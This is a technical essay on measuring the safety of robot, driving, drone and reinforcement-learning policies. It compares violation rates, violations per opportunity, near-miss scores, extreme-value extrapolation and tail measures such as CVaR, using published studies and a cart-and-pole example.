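Dividing violations by time doesn't help when a policy stays idle for the whole episode. A robot arm that hovers above a table for a minute has zero violations per second, the same as one that clears the table without a violation. *SafeStage* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, warns that a low violation rate can come from rarely acting or from failing before the dangerous part of the task. Its main measure is therefore the share of episodes that are both successful and safe.

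This problem is common among current robot policies. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies that control a simulated arm using camera images and a written instruction. The 200 household tasks included taking an object from a crowded table without knocking anything over. Before any training on these tasks, the policies completed at most 1.8% of them but committed no violation in 78% to 83% of episodes. In half to four fifths of those safe episodes, the arm never touched a relevant object.

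Peng and colleagues call an episode "engaged" once any part of the arm touches an object that matters to the task. The violation rate then splits into two factors:

violation rate = share of episodes engaged × violation rate among engaged episodes

The split changes the interpretation of their training results. They trained the policies on safe demonstrations and measured the violation rate again.

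| Policy | Violation rate before | Violation rate after |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 22.3% | 17.5% |
| π0 | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| SmolVLA | 16.8% | 37.3% |

By this measure, safe demonstrations made two of the three policies more dangerous, although the violation rate among engaged episodes fell for all three. For π0.5, that rate fell from 54% to 21%, while the share of episodes engaged rose from 41% to 84%. The other two policies engaged so much more often that their total violations rose despite the lower rate.

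The choice of denominator also determines which trained policy ranks first. π0 was engaged and safe in 72% of all episodes, against about 66% for π0.5. Among engaged episodes, π0.5 was safe in 79% and π0 in about 75%. Matching these two policies on performance clearly favors π0.5, which had fewer violations while completing almost the same share of tasks (31.8%, against 32.0% for π0).

### Violations per opportunity

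Engagement is a coarse measure, because an arm that brushes a cup once counts the same as one that moves ten cups. *SafeManip*, first released in May 2026, counts each occasion when something could go wrong. Most of its safety rules, which fall into eight categories, begin with a trigger. For example, once the robot grasps an object, the robot must hold it stably until release. Each grasp is a triggered event in which the rule is either kept or broken. After a violation, the monitoring program waits for the robot to recover and starts again, so it can record several violations in one episode.

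For each rule, let N be the number of triggered events over all episodes, V the number of violations and U the number of time steps spent in violation. The two main measures are

violations per event = V / N

unsafe time per event = U / N

Suppose one robot grasps two objects and drops one, while another grasps twenty and drops two. The second has twice as many violations, but it drops only 10% of the objects it grasps, compared with 50% for the first.

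A robot that stalls before grasping anything has no events, so its record contains no evidence about how well it grasps. *SafeManip* detects this with a third measure:

coverage = rules triggered in the episode / rules triggered in human demonstrations of the task

Low coverage means that a policy's safety scores come from a small part of the task.

In one experiment, a policy called GR00T was told to put safety before success, either in a short prompt or in a long one that listed specific hazards. The share of tasks completed fell from 43.9% to 26.4% with the short prompt and 6.9% with the long one. The share of episodes with a violation fell only from 71.8% to 69.4% and 65.1%, respectively. Judged by violation rate alone, the long prompt was best, even though the policy rarely completed a task with it.

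### What seven robot policies did

The researchers tested seven policies on 40 tabletop tasks from the LIBERO collection, and five of them on 50 kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa365 collection. Each policy attempted each of its tasks 50 times. The share of episodes with at least one violation ranged across policies from 29% to 42% in the kitchen and from 3% to 27% on the tabletop.

Robots triggered more events in failed episodes than in successful ones, through retries and accidental contacts. They also had between 1.7 and 7 times as many violations per event, so the extra events alone don't explain why failed episodes had more violations.

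Longer tasks gave the robots more chances to go wrong, and the robots also went wrong more often per chance. Dividing violations by events helped to separate these two effects. In the kitchen, the share of episodes with a violation rose fivefold, from 12% on the simplest tasks to 60% on the longest, while violations per event rose two and a half times, from about 0.03 to 0.075.

The kitchen robots triggered between 8 and 19 collision events per episode, but only about two events for releasing an object. Collisions therefore dominated the raw counts and looked like the worse hazard, although the risk per event was similar for both.

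The policies ranked in the same order by share of rules broken as by violations per event in both collections, so the correction made no difference to the ranking. The simpler measure would have been enough to identify the safest of these policies. *ManiGuard* shows that it can't be relied on for this when some policies are mostly idle.

*SafeManip* also concludes that more capable policies aren't necessarily safer. They clearly were safer on the tabletop tasks, where the correlation between success and violations per event was −0.99. In the kitchen, the correlation was +0.66, which the researchers take as a sign that policies can be more capable without being safer. But that figure comes from five policies, and five unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation at least that strong about a fifth of the time. The kitchen results don't show that more capable policies are safer, but they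 are only weak evidence that they are more dangerous.

### Which opportunities should count

A critic can object that avoiding dangerous situations is part of being safe. A driver who takes a quiet road to avoid a bad junction has fewer opportunities to crash, but dividing crashes by opportunities leaves that reduction out of the measure.

The objection applies to one of *SafeManip*'s own experiments. The researchers compared three ways of training GR00T, which raised its success rate from 17.8% to 54.7%. Violations fell by 26% between the least and most successful versions. But triggered events fell by 26% as well, so violations per event hardly changed, staying between 0.049 and 0.055. The researchers conclude that the better-trained policy was no more reliable at each opportunity. That is correct, but its kitchen still had a quarter fewer violations, and it got more of the work done. Anyone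 who has to clean up would call it safer. (The prompt experiment gives a different success rate for the most successful version, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be combined.)

Violations per event are useful for diagnosing a policy's skill or predicting what would happen if someone gave it more to do, but violations per completed task or per hour of work are closer to what an owner cares about.

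A second difficulty is that the policy itself produces many of the events. A clumsy robot that grasps the same cup ten times and drops it once has a lower violation rate than a robot that grasps it once and drops it, because every grasp adds an event to the denominator. For collisions, the trigger in *SafeManip* is an unwanted contact that lasts for some time, so the contacts a robot avoids do not lower its rate. For cross-contamination, such as touching clean dishes after raw food, the rate exceeds one violation per event because one trigger can lead to several violations.

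The cart-and-pole example has the same problem. Suppose an opportunity begins whenever the pole goes past 7°, and counts as a violation if the pole reaches 9° before coming back. Policy A, from the first example, went past 7° once in ten episodes and reached 9.5°, so its violation rate is 100%. Policy B went past 7° in all ten episodes but never reached 9°, so its rate is zero. Because A had only one opportunity, a single violation gives it the worst possible score, even though it went past 7° much less often than B.

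A tester can avoid this by creating the opportunities. Giving every cart the same 100 sideways pushes, at the same strengths and times, would fix the denominator at 100 for every policy. The share of pushes that sent the pole past 9°, and the average exceedance in the steps after each push, would then be comparable even between policies that behave very differently. The cart would have to be reset before each push, because otherwise a policy that fell at the third push would not be tested on the other 97.

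## Whether near misses predict failures

If harm begins only at the unsafe threshold, a near miss does no damage, so it makes sense to count it against a policy only if policies with more near misses, or closer ones, later fail more often. Road-safety researchers have spent more than fifty years studying whether near misses predict crashes, because crashes at any one place are too rare to wait for.

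### Conflicts and crashes on the road

Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, proposed time to collision as a scale of danger for identifying near misses objectively. Around the same time, others developed the traffic conflict technique, in which observers at a junction count conflicts, situations in which two road users will collide unless one brakes or swerves.

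Conflict counts can predict crashes if conflicts occur in a stable proportion to crashes. Laureshyn, De Ceunynck and colleagues (2017), in *In search of the severity dimension of traffic events*, describe the usual picture of traffic events as a pyramid, with many safe encounters at the base, fewer conflicts in the middle and very few serious crashes at the top. They cite half a dozen studies, published between 1985 and 2013, that found a strong correlation between serious conflicts and crashes.

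A correlation between conflicts and crashes across junctions is weaker evidence than it seems, because busy junctions have more of both. To show that conflicts carry extra information about crashes, researchers have to account for the amount of traffic.

In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) carried out a large-scale comparison of hard braking and crashes on road segments in California and Virginia. They used the rate of hard braking per mile from cars connected to Google's Android Auto and ten years of police-reported crashes. After allowing for road type, number of lanes and the presence of ramps, they found that segments with more hard braking had more crashes, and the result was statistically significant in both states.

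The effect is small, especially in California. In the study's model, the crash rate rises with the hard-braking rate raised to the power 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. Assuming the model uses natural logarithms, doubling the hard-braking rate is associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only about 1% more in California. A ramp on the road segment was associated with about three and a half times as many crashes in California, so ramp locations would be far more useful than braking data for predicting crashes there.

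The California freeway segment with the highest crash rate is a merge that had more than 80 crashes in ten years. Drivers there braked hard over 70 times as often as on the average California freeway. In the fitted model, that much extra braking is associated with only about 9% more crashes, so this segment makes the link between hard braking and crashes look stronger than it is across the state.

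Near misses are attractive because they are so common. Li and colleagues found hard braking on 18 times as many road segments as had reported crashes. But they compared braking from a recent month with crashes from earlier years, so their results apply only to factors that change slowly, such as road layout.

They also compared roads, whereas a tester wants to compare drivers. At a bad merge, all drivers are more likely to brake hard and more likely to crash. But if two drivers use the same road, the one who brakes hard more often could be either more reckless or quicker to react. A driving policy that never braked would be unsafe, yet it would have no hard-braking events.

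### When a crash is not a worse near miss

Near misses predict crashes well only if both have the same causes. In many near misses, a driver notices the danger late and brakes just in time. If most crashes involve drivers who never notice the danger, better brakes might reduce near misses without reducing crashes.

Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, found signs of such a mismatch in data from the 100-car study, which recorded people's everyday driving. They looked at events in which the driver's car hit or nearly hit the vehicle in front. Two statistical methods both showed a severe discrepancy between the near-crashes and the crashes.

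They judged that the crashes of this type in the study had little relevance to improving safety. This could be true if many of them were minor bumps, in which case a count of failures would also be a poor measure of danger.

More recent evidence is more favorable to near misses. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), from the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a later and larger recording project and compared them with crashes and ordinary driving. It concluded that near-crashes are useful substitutes for studying events of moderate and high severity, but that the match with the most extreme crashes, which matter most, still needs improvement.

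How well near misses predict crashes also depends on the measure used. June-Young Park and colleagues used drone recordings of junctions to compare several measures with crashes. Times Higher Education's *Towards Enhanced Intersection Safety* reports that conflicts with a low time to collision were strongly linked to rear-end crashes before the stop line, but other measures worked better for other crash types and parts of the junction.

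Closeness also doesn't measure how bad the crash would have been. Laureshyn and colleagues point out that narrowly avoiding a light touch is less serious than narrowly avoiding a severe injury. They combine closeness in time with how much each road user's velocity would have changed in a collision. They quote a rule of thumb that the share of two-vehicle collisions that kill someone rises with the fourth power of the velocity change, so doubling the change makes a death about 16 times as likely.

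Borsos (2019), in *Applying Extreme Value Models to Surrogate Measures for Traffic Safety Analysis*, found little or no relation between closeness and speed among the most extreme encounters at a junction in Minsk. If the closest encounters had also been the fastest, measuring closeness alone would have been enough.

Risk severity has a similar problem with the pole. A pole at 8° that is swinging quickly outwards is in more danger than one at 8.5° that is already returning to vertical, but the second scores higher because risk severity uses only the angle.

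### From near misses to a failure rate

A correlation between near misses and crashes shows which of two junctions is likely to have more crashes, but not how many to expect. Older estimates multiplied the number of near misses by a fixed ratio. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, instead estimates the chance of a failure from how quickly near misses become rarer as they get more severe.

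For the pole, a tester would record the largest exceedance in each episode that passes the margin. Call this peak exceedance Y. If the margin is high enough, the chance that Y is greater than some value y approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale, σ, controls how spread out the peaks are. The shape, ξ, controls what happens far from the margin:

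- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail, in which each further degree cuts the chance by the same factor.
- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavier, and extreme peaks are more common than the exponential would suggest.
- If ξ is negative, the tail stops at σ/|ξ|, and no peak can be larger.

The mean peak exceedance is σ/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1. The chance of failure per episode is P(Y > y) times the fraction of episodes that cross the margin.

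Suppose that 10% of a policy's episodes pass the 7° margin, and that their peaks exceed it by 1° on average. The episode ends at 12°, 5° past the margin. With an exponential tail, the chance of passing 12° is 0.1 × e^(−5), or about 0.07% per episode. With a shape of 0.2 and a scale of 0.8, which give the same mean, it is 0.1 × 2.25^(−5), or about 0.17%. With a shape of −0.25 and a scale of 1.25, the mean is again 1° but the tail stops at exactly 12°, so the pole never falls.

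| Tail | Chance of passing 9° | Chance of passing 10° | Chance of passing 12° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier (ξ = 0.2, σ = 0.8) | 1.32% | 0.61% | 0.17% |
| Exponential (ξ = 0, σ = 1) | 1.35% | 0.50% | 0.07% |
| Bounded (ξ = −0.25, σ = 1.25) | 1.30% | 0.26% | 0% |

The three tails are almost identical at 9°. In 1,000 episodes, about 13 would cross the unsafe threshold whichever tail was correct, so we couldn't tell from the unsafe-episode rate which one was. But the predicted number of falls would range from none to nearly two.

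The calculation also needs the fraction of episodes that pass the margin and the peak of each one, neither of which risk severity includes. The peaks come from the same recordings that a tester uses to calculate severity, so reporting them requires no further recordings.

*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) lists the advantages of this approach over the conflict technique: it needs no crash records and doesn't assume a fixed ratio of conflicts to crashes. The approach does assume that behaviour changes smoothly enough between the observed near misses and the unobserved failures for a curve fitted to the near misses to extend to the failures.

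### Seventeen crashes in Leeds

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) tested the method against real crashes at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, where police had recorded 17 crashes between vehicles in three years.

They simulated an hour of morning traffic at each junction five times. They did this with two versions of the simulated drivers, one that followed fixed rules for keeping their distance and one controlled by a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of recorded traffic. They took the lowest time to collision in each conflict and fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the lowest of these values. They then used the fitted distribution to calculate how often the time to collision would reach zero.

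With the neural network, the method predicted a crash rate within the 95% interval for the real rate at all five junctions and identified the junction with the most crashes. With the rule-following drivers, it gave no useful prediction at any junction.

The test was an easy one to pass, however. The intervals were wide because there were so few crashes. For a junction with three crashes in three years, the interval ran from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals. A guess of one a year everywhere would have had an average error of 0.53 crashes, against 0.61 for the method. (Both guesses have the benefit of hindsight.)

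The predictions also depended heavily on how the researchers combined the data. They first fitted a separate curve to each simulated hour and averaged the five predictions. When they instead fitted one curve to all five hours together, only three of the five predictions fell within the intervals. At one junction, the prediction dropped from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01.

The shape of the tail explains much of this. All the curves fitted to the neural network's traffic had a negative shape parameter, so each had a largest possible value. At the junction where the prediction collapsed, the time to collision could fall at most about 1.43 seconds below its threshold of 1.4 seconds under the combined curve, so a crash, which means a time of zero, was only just possible. At another junction, the curve ended before the time reached zero, so the method predicted no crashes, although two had occurred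 there.

Counting simulated crashes directly gave even worse estimates. In five hours, the neural network crashed once at one junction and 27 times at another, equivalent to 1,752 and 47,304 crashes a year. The real rates were 0.67 and 2.67. It never crashed at the other three junctions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network's training data contained many near misses but almost no crashes, so it learned to imitate only the near misses.

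This result matters for testing control policies because people usually count unsafe episodes in a simulator. A simulator can be realistic for ordinary driving and near misses but not at the point of failure. Extrapolating from near misses could then be more accurate than counting simulated failures.

### Policies that stop just short

Extrapolation fails when a controller holds a steady position just inside a limit. Policy B in the earlier example leaned at 8.5° at every step, so its peak exceedance was 1.5° in every episode. An exponential tail with that mean gives a chance of e^(−5/1.5), or 3.6%, of passing 12° in each episode. But the policy's peaks didn't vary, and nothing in the data suggests that it would ever reach 9°, let alone 12°.

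A tester who also fitted the shape parameter, ξ, would notice the problem. When ξ is below −1, peaks become more common towards the largest possible value and then stop abruptly, as happens when a controller holds a limit. The usual method of fitting the curve is also unreliable in that range.

The rule-following drivers in Leeds produced shapes like this. At four of the five junctions the fitted shape was below −1, and at the fifth the predicted crash rate was zero. Liu and colleagues think the model's default settings were the cause, because earlier studies had succeeded after adjusting the same model to local traffic. But they note that its rules keep the cars at a safe distance and prevent them from crashing. The near misses came from those rules, so they had little to do with how real drivers lose control.

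None of this proves that policy B is safe. Its risk depends on what might push it off its chosen angle, such as a bump or a faulty sensor. Undisturbed episodes contain no evidence about that, but the sideways pushes described earlier would provide some.

Training can make this problem more common. If the reward penalizes every step past 7°, a policy may learn to hold the pole at 6.9°. It would then have no near misses but would be hardly safer than one that holds it at 7.1°. Human drivers don't adjust their driving to lower a researcher's conflict count, so the evidence from traffic may not apply to a policy trained on the same measure used to test it.

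Extrapolation can also underestimate the chance of failure. Suppose the cart can't accelerate fast enough to get back under the pole once it tips past 10°, so every episode that passes 10° ends in a fall. In the example with the exponential tail, the true chance of a fall would be 0.5%, about seven times the predicted 0.07%. Most of the near misses would be below 10°, where the policy still had control, so they wouldn't show that recovery becomes impossible past that angle.

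The method also can't predict failures that the monitored quantity doesn't measure, such as a cart rolling off the end of the track.

### How far apart drones have to stay

Aviation regulators have built near misses into their safety tests. The pilot of an ordinary aircraft must see and avoid other traffic. A drone has nobody on board to do this, so engineers test whether its detection and avoidance system keeps it "well clear" of other aircraft, and they count each failure as a loss of well clear.

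Chen, Gill and colleagues, in *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*, define this with three quantities. A loss occurs when all three are below their limits at once:

- the horizontal distance by which the aircraft would miss each other if both flew straight on at constant speed
- their current difference in height
- a modified time to closest approach, τ.

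When the horizontal distance r between the aircraft is greater than the limit D on the horizontal miss distance,

τ = (r² − D²) / (r × closing speed)

When r is D or less, τ is zero, so a slow approach at close range counts as dangerous. The plain time to collision can miss such an approach.

Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, 6,000 feet apart, and closing at 300 feet per second on a collision course. With D at 2,000 feet and a limit of 15 seconds on τ, the aircraft are still well clear, because τ is about 17.8 seconds. With D at 2,500 feet and a limit of 25 seconds, τ is about 16.5 seconds, and they have already lost well clear.

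A near mid-air collision is a much closer encounter than a loss of well clear. It occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, and engineers use it as a stand-in for a collision. Losing well clear is like the pole passing the safety margin, and a near mid-air collision is like the pole crossing the unsafe threshold.

*Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations* (Wu, Lee and Cone, 2019) compared four candidate definitions of "well clear", the separation a drone should keep from other aircraft, for encounters with aircraft without transponders. All four set the vertical separation threshold at 450 feet. The last column shows the chance that a loss of well clear becomes a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft takes avoiding action.

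| Horizontal limit | Time limit | Losses of well clear | Chance of a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 ft | 15 s | 6,200 | 6.9% |
| 2,000 ft | 15 s | 8,120 | 5% |
| 2,200 ft | 0 s | 8,170 | 5% |
| 2,500 ft | 25 s | 11,020 | 3.7% |

The simulated flights behind these counts contained 434 near mid-air collisions, whichever definition the researchers used. A larger protected zone counts more distant encounters as losses, so a smaller share of losses become near mid-air collisions. (The percentages come from an earlier study, so they differ slightly from 434 divided by each count.) The ratio of near misses to failures therefore depends on the choice of outer boundary, as it does for a pole with a 7° margin.

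The ratio also depends on the policy. In simulations of small drones that used the 2,000-foot definition, avoidance software cut losses of well clear to about 9% of their former number and near mid-air collisions to about 2%. Each remaining loss was therefore roughly a quarter as likely to become a near mid-air collision as it was without the software. Counting only losses would have understated how much the software reduced the danger.

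This is strong evidence against using one fixed ratio between near misses and failures for different policies. The software reduced both, so the change in near misses correctly predicted the direction of the change in failures. But when two policies have similar numbers of near misses, the one with more could easily have fewer failures if it is better at recovering.

Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the candidate definitions in how well the avoidance software prevented near mid-air collisions. The standards committee chose the definition with limits of 2,200 feet and 450 feet and no time limit, partly because it lets drones use shorter-range sensors.

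### A score for each loss of well clear

Drone testers also score how deep each loss is. Serres, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2*, use a measure called the severity of loss of well clear, which runs from 0% when the aircraft are still well clear to 100% when both are in the same place at the same time. It then feeds into a scale with five levels:

| Level | Condition |
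|---|---|
| Minimum | Any loss of well clear |
| Minor | A severity of at least 50%, or a relative speed of at least 205 knots |
| Major | Both |
| Hazardous | A near mid-air collision |
| Catastrophic | A collision |

The scale includes speed, which partly addresses the objection that closeness doesn't measure consequences. It doesn't include duration, which risk severity and the time-integrated measures from road traffic do.

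Serres and colleagues also calculated the probability that an encounter would move from each stage to the next, from its start to a loss of well clear, then through two grades of severity to a near mid-air collision. These probabilities show where a system fails. A single average would not distinguish a drone that often loses well clear but nearly always recovers from one that rarely loses it but recovers badly.

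The severity score has the same weakness as a margin set by hand, because halfway into a large zone is a different distance from halfway into a small one. Wu and colleagues therefore didn't use it to compare definitions of well clear. They recorded the smallest cylinder around the drone that the other aircraft entered, keeping the proportions of the cylinder used to define a near mid-air collision. A score of 2 means that the smallest cylinder entered had a radius of 1,000 feet and extended 200 feet above and below the drone. This score measures the worst moment, and its scale doesn't depend on the definition of well clear.

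### Learned driving policies

Most near-miss scores for driving have never been checked against failures in this way. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that their values depend mainly on assumptions, such as constant speed, rather than on calibration against real collisions.

*Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison with collisions. It introduces FutureRisk, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely and persistently a car approaches an unsafe state over four seconds. FutureRisk is one of the measures most similar to risk severity in current work on driving.

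FutureRisk starts with a simple estimate of how much time a driver needs to avoid each nearby road user:

time needed = reaction time + closing speed / available deceleration + an allowance for uncertainty

A neural network then adjusts the typical value up or down by at most a factor of two, depending on the situation. Another part of the network estimates when a critical event happens, meaning a collision or an unusually hard evasive movement. The program combines the two into a risk for each road user, applies a limited correction, and calculates the total as

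R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)(1 − R₃)…

Two road users with a risk of 0.3 each give a combined risk of 0.51. The combined risk grows with traffic, so Luo and colleagues compare policies only in identical scenes.

On simulated accident data, FutureRisk had a 0.793 chance of scoring a randomly chosen collision higher than a randomly chosen safe drive, where guessing gives 0.5. The best existing measure, a version of time to collision that allows for turning, reached 0.685. GSSM, a recent measure trained on ordinary driving, reached only 0.567 when applied without retraining.

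These figures don't show that near misses predict later failures. FutureRisk uses the recorded movements over the full four seconds, including any collision, so it mostly detects collisions that have already happened. Testing prediction would require scoring a policy on one set of drives and counting its collisions on another.

Two other results suggest that near misses and collisions are partly separate. Without training on the timing of critical events, the network became slightly better at recognising collisions (0.821), but its scores for safe drives were much less closely related to how sharply anyone had to brake or swerve. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of distance rules, matched the sharpness of evasive action better than any other measure, but it had the lowest score for recognising collisions (0.529) and was almost useless for finding them.

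FutureRisk was also used to compare four learned driving policies, on 13 to 15 clips each. The same two policies were safest by both FutureRisk and collision rate. Of the other two, UniAD had more collisions, but VAD had the higher average risk.

One clip shows how the two measures can disagree. UniAD collided and had a FutureRisk score of 0.962, while VAD scored 0.975 without colliding within the four seconds, because it had come within 3.4 metres of another vehicle and was still closing at about 4 metres per second. At that speed, it would have hit the vehicle less than a second later, so the two drives were probably about equally dangerous, as their scores suggest.

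The average risk was 0.382 for UniAD and 0.423 for VAD, and Luo and colleagues attribute almost all of the gap to this clip. But they removed it only from VAD's average, which fell to 0.383. Removing it from both gives about 0.34 for UniAD and 0.38 for VAD, so the gap is as wide as before. Even so, 15 clips are too few to show which will crash more often.

These four policies learned to drive from recorded examples. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, the closest thing to a test is Hao's robot arm, whose small clearance around the training pillars was a sign that it would hit larger ones. That is encouraging, but it comes from one task, and larger pillars directly reduce clearance. A slippery joint or a delayed sensor might have produced a different result.

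Lim and colleagues calculated severity and the unsafe-episode rate from the same episodes, so their results can't show whether near misses predict failures. The two scores will be related even if near misses predict nothing, because every unsafe episode raises both.

The missing experiment would be easy to run on the cart and pole. Researchers could train a few hundred policies, score each one's near misses in one set of episodes, and count its falls in a separate set with bumps and sensor noise. The most useful comparison would be among policies with no unsafe episodes in the first set. Their unsafe-episode rates are all zero, so researchers could use only the near misses to predict which will fall.

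## Variation between episodes and the number of episodes needed

Nobody can test whether near misses predict falls without first measuring each policy's near misses reliably. A mean risk severity averages over steps, over episodes and usually over several training runs, and the results can vary at each level:

- **Within an episode**, the exceedance changes from step to step.
- **Between episodes**, the same policy does better on some runs than on others, because starting states and disturbances differ.
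- **Between training seeds**, the policy itself changes. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, and training again with a new seed produces a different policy.

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) also treats variation between training runs separately from variation between episodes of one finished policy. Mean severity doesn't distinguish these kinds of variation. All four cases below have a mean severity of 0.20° over ten-step episodes.

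| What happens | Where the variation is | Unsafe-episode rate |
|---|---|---|
| The pole leans at 7.2° at every step | Nowhere | 0% |
| Every episode has one step at exactly 9° and nine at 5° | Within episodes | 0% |
| One episode in ten has five steps at 11° (policy C) | Within and between episodes | 10% |
| Of ten trained policies, nine never pass 7° and one leans at exactly 9° throughout | Between seeds | 0% |

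Someone who installs the bad policy from the last row gets ten times the reported severity in every episode.

Readers can calculate the spread between episodes from the unsafe-episode rate alone. Each episode scores 0 or 1, so a rate of p means a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.3 for a rate of 10%. A given mean severity, however, can occur with almost any spread, as the three policies from the first example show.

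| Policy | Mean severity | Standard deviation between episodes | Mean of the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.025° | 0.075° | 0.25° |
| B | 1.5° | 0° | 1.5° |
| C | 0.20° | 0.6° | 2.0° |

A low mean severity therefore doesn't support the claim by Lim and colleagues that their method prevents high-variance behavior. But the standard deviation would be a poor safety score, because B would get the best possible score, zero, for leaning equally far in every episode. The mean of the worst 10% of episodes is more useful. It ranks C as the most dangerous policy, whereas the overall mean ranks B as the most dangerous.

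### The mean of the worst episodes

The last column of the table is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure that comes from finance. To calculate it for the worst 10% of 100 episodes, sort the episodes by severity and average the ten highest. (The notation varies. Some researchers write this as CVaR with a subscript of 0.1, while *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the share of episodes left out, which would be 0.9.)

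An equivalent formula shows how close CVaR is to risk severity. If S is the severity of an episode and α is the chosen fraction,

CVaR = min over η of [ η + (1/α) × average of max(0, S − η) ]

The average inside the brackets has the same form as risk severity, with episodes instead of steps and η instead of the 7° margin. The minimum occurs where η separates the worst fraction of episodes from the rest, so the data determine this margin. The tester chooses the fraction instead, and that choice can also reverse a ranking. Averaging the worst 20% of episodes gives C a score of 1.0° and leaves B at 1.5°, so B is the worst again.

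CVaR can also apply to individual steps. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) limits the CVaR of a quantity such as a robot's speed. In its navigation task, the quantity is always 0 or 1, so averaging it can't show how severe a violation is. For the pole, the worst 1% of steps average 9.5° for A, 8.5° for B and 11° for C. This score ranks B safest, and it is less sensitive to a single extreme step than the worst-moment score.

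### Safe averages with unsafe tails

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how much the average cost can hide about unsafe episodes under standard safe-learning methods. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps in Safety-Gymnasium and summed the cost of each episode. The usual requirement is a mean cost of at most 25, and they applied the same limit to the mean of the worst ten episodes.

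Their results include these averages over three training runs. OQ-SAC is their own method, which penalises the predicted CVaR of the cost.

| Task | Method | Return | Mean cost | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| Push a box among hazards | SAC-Lag | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| Push a box among hazards | OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| Run below a speed limit | SAC-Lag | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
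| Run below a speed limit | OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |

The policies in the first three rows all meet the usual requirement but fail badly in their worst episodes. Costs are never negative, so the ratio of the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes to the overall mean can be at most ten. In the box-pushing task the ratio was about ten for both methods, so nearly all the cost came from one episode in ten. For SAC-Lag's running policy the ratio was only 1.9 because violations were common. In 200 episodes of one such policy, 85 had a cost above 250.

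Another experiment shows that counting episodes doesn't solve the problem. Tetteh and Fleming trained five policies, each with a different number of hazards, and counted an episode as safe if its total cost was 25 or less.

| Hazards | Return | Safe episodes | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

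The policies for four and sixteen hazards have almost the same share of safe episodes, but the cost of the worst episodes is nearly five times as high with sixteen. The policy for two hazards has the fewest unsafe episodes, but the average cost of those six must be at least 177, compared with 41 for the ten unsafe episodes with one hazard. These are single training runs, so they are weak evidence about the effect of adding hazards, but they show that a count and a tail average can rank real policies differently.

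Tetteh and Fleming also plotted how the cost built up during 40 episodes per task. In the worst navigation episodes, the robots kept committing violations for large parts of the run. A CVaR of episode totals doesn't show this variation within episodes.

### Training on the tail

For years, researchers have trained policies to limit CVaR, but they haven't always reported it. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) constrains the CVaR of the cost, but Tetteh and Fleming point out that its main benchmark tables give the mean cost. They credit *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with reporting the means of the worst half and the worst quarter of episodes.

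A limit on CVaR is stricter in principle than a limit on the failure rate. If the worst 2% of episodes have an average cost within the limit, at most 2% of episodes can exceed it, because if more did, every episode in the worst 2% would be over the limit and so would their average. Still, methods trained with a CVaR limit often exceeded the allowed failure rate. In experiments by Tangri and Calliess that allowed 2% of episodes to exceed a cost limit, CVaR-CPO exceeded it in an average of 3.8%, 1.5% and 2.0% of episodes on the three tasks, and CPPO in 4.8%, 4.5% and 35.4%.

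Noise is one likely reason. The worst 2% of a batch of 100 episodes is two episodes, so the training signal depends on very little data. Tangri and Calliess show that the squared relative error of a CVaR estimate grows roughly in proportion to 1/α as the fraction α shrinks.

Penalising the tail wasn't always necessary either. OQ-SAC met the tail limit in every training run on three of four speed-limit tasks, but on the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming also tried penalising the mean cost, that version met the limit too. Nothing they tried met it on the navigation tasks. They tested four kinds of stricter constraint on the goal-reaching task, and as the penalties rose, the return fell towards zero while the cost in the worst 10% of episodes stayed above about 130.

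### Which score needs fewer episodes

Under a certain condition, measuring risk severity requires fewer episodes than counting failures, because near misses are more common than failures.

Let p be the share of episodes that pass the unsafe threshold and q the share that pass the safety margin. Among the episodes that pass the margin, let m be the mean severity and c the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. All other episodes score zero. The mean severity is then qm, and the mean of the squared severity is qm²(1 + c²), so the variance between episodes is

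qm²(1 + c²) − q²m²

Dividing by N, the number of episodes, gives the squared standard error of the mean. Dividing again by (qm)² gives the squared relative error:

severity: ((1 + c²)/q − 1) / N

For the count, every unsafe episode scores exactly 1, so c is zero and p replaces q:

unsafe-episode rate: (1/p − 1) / N

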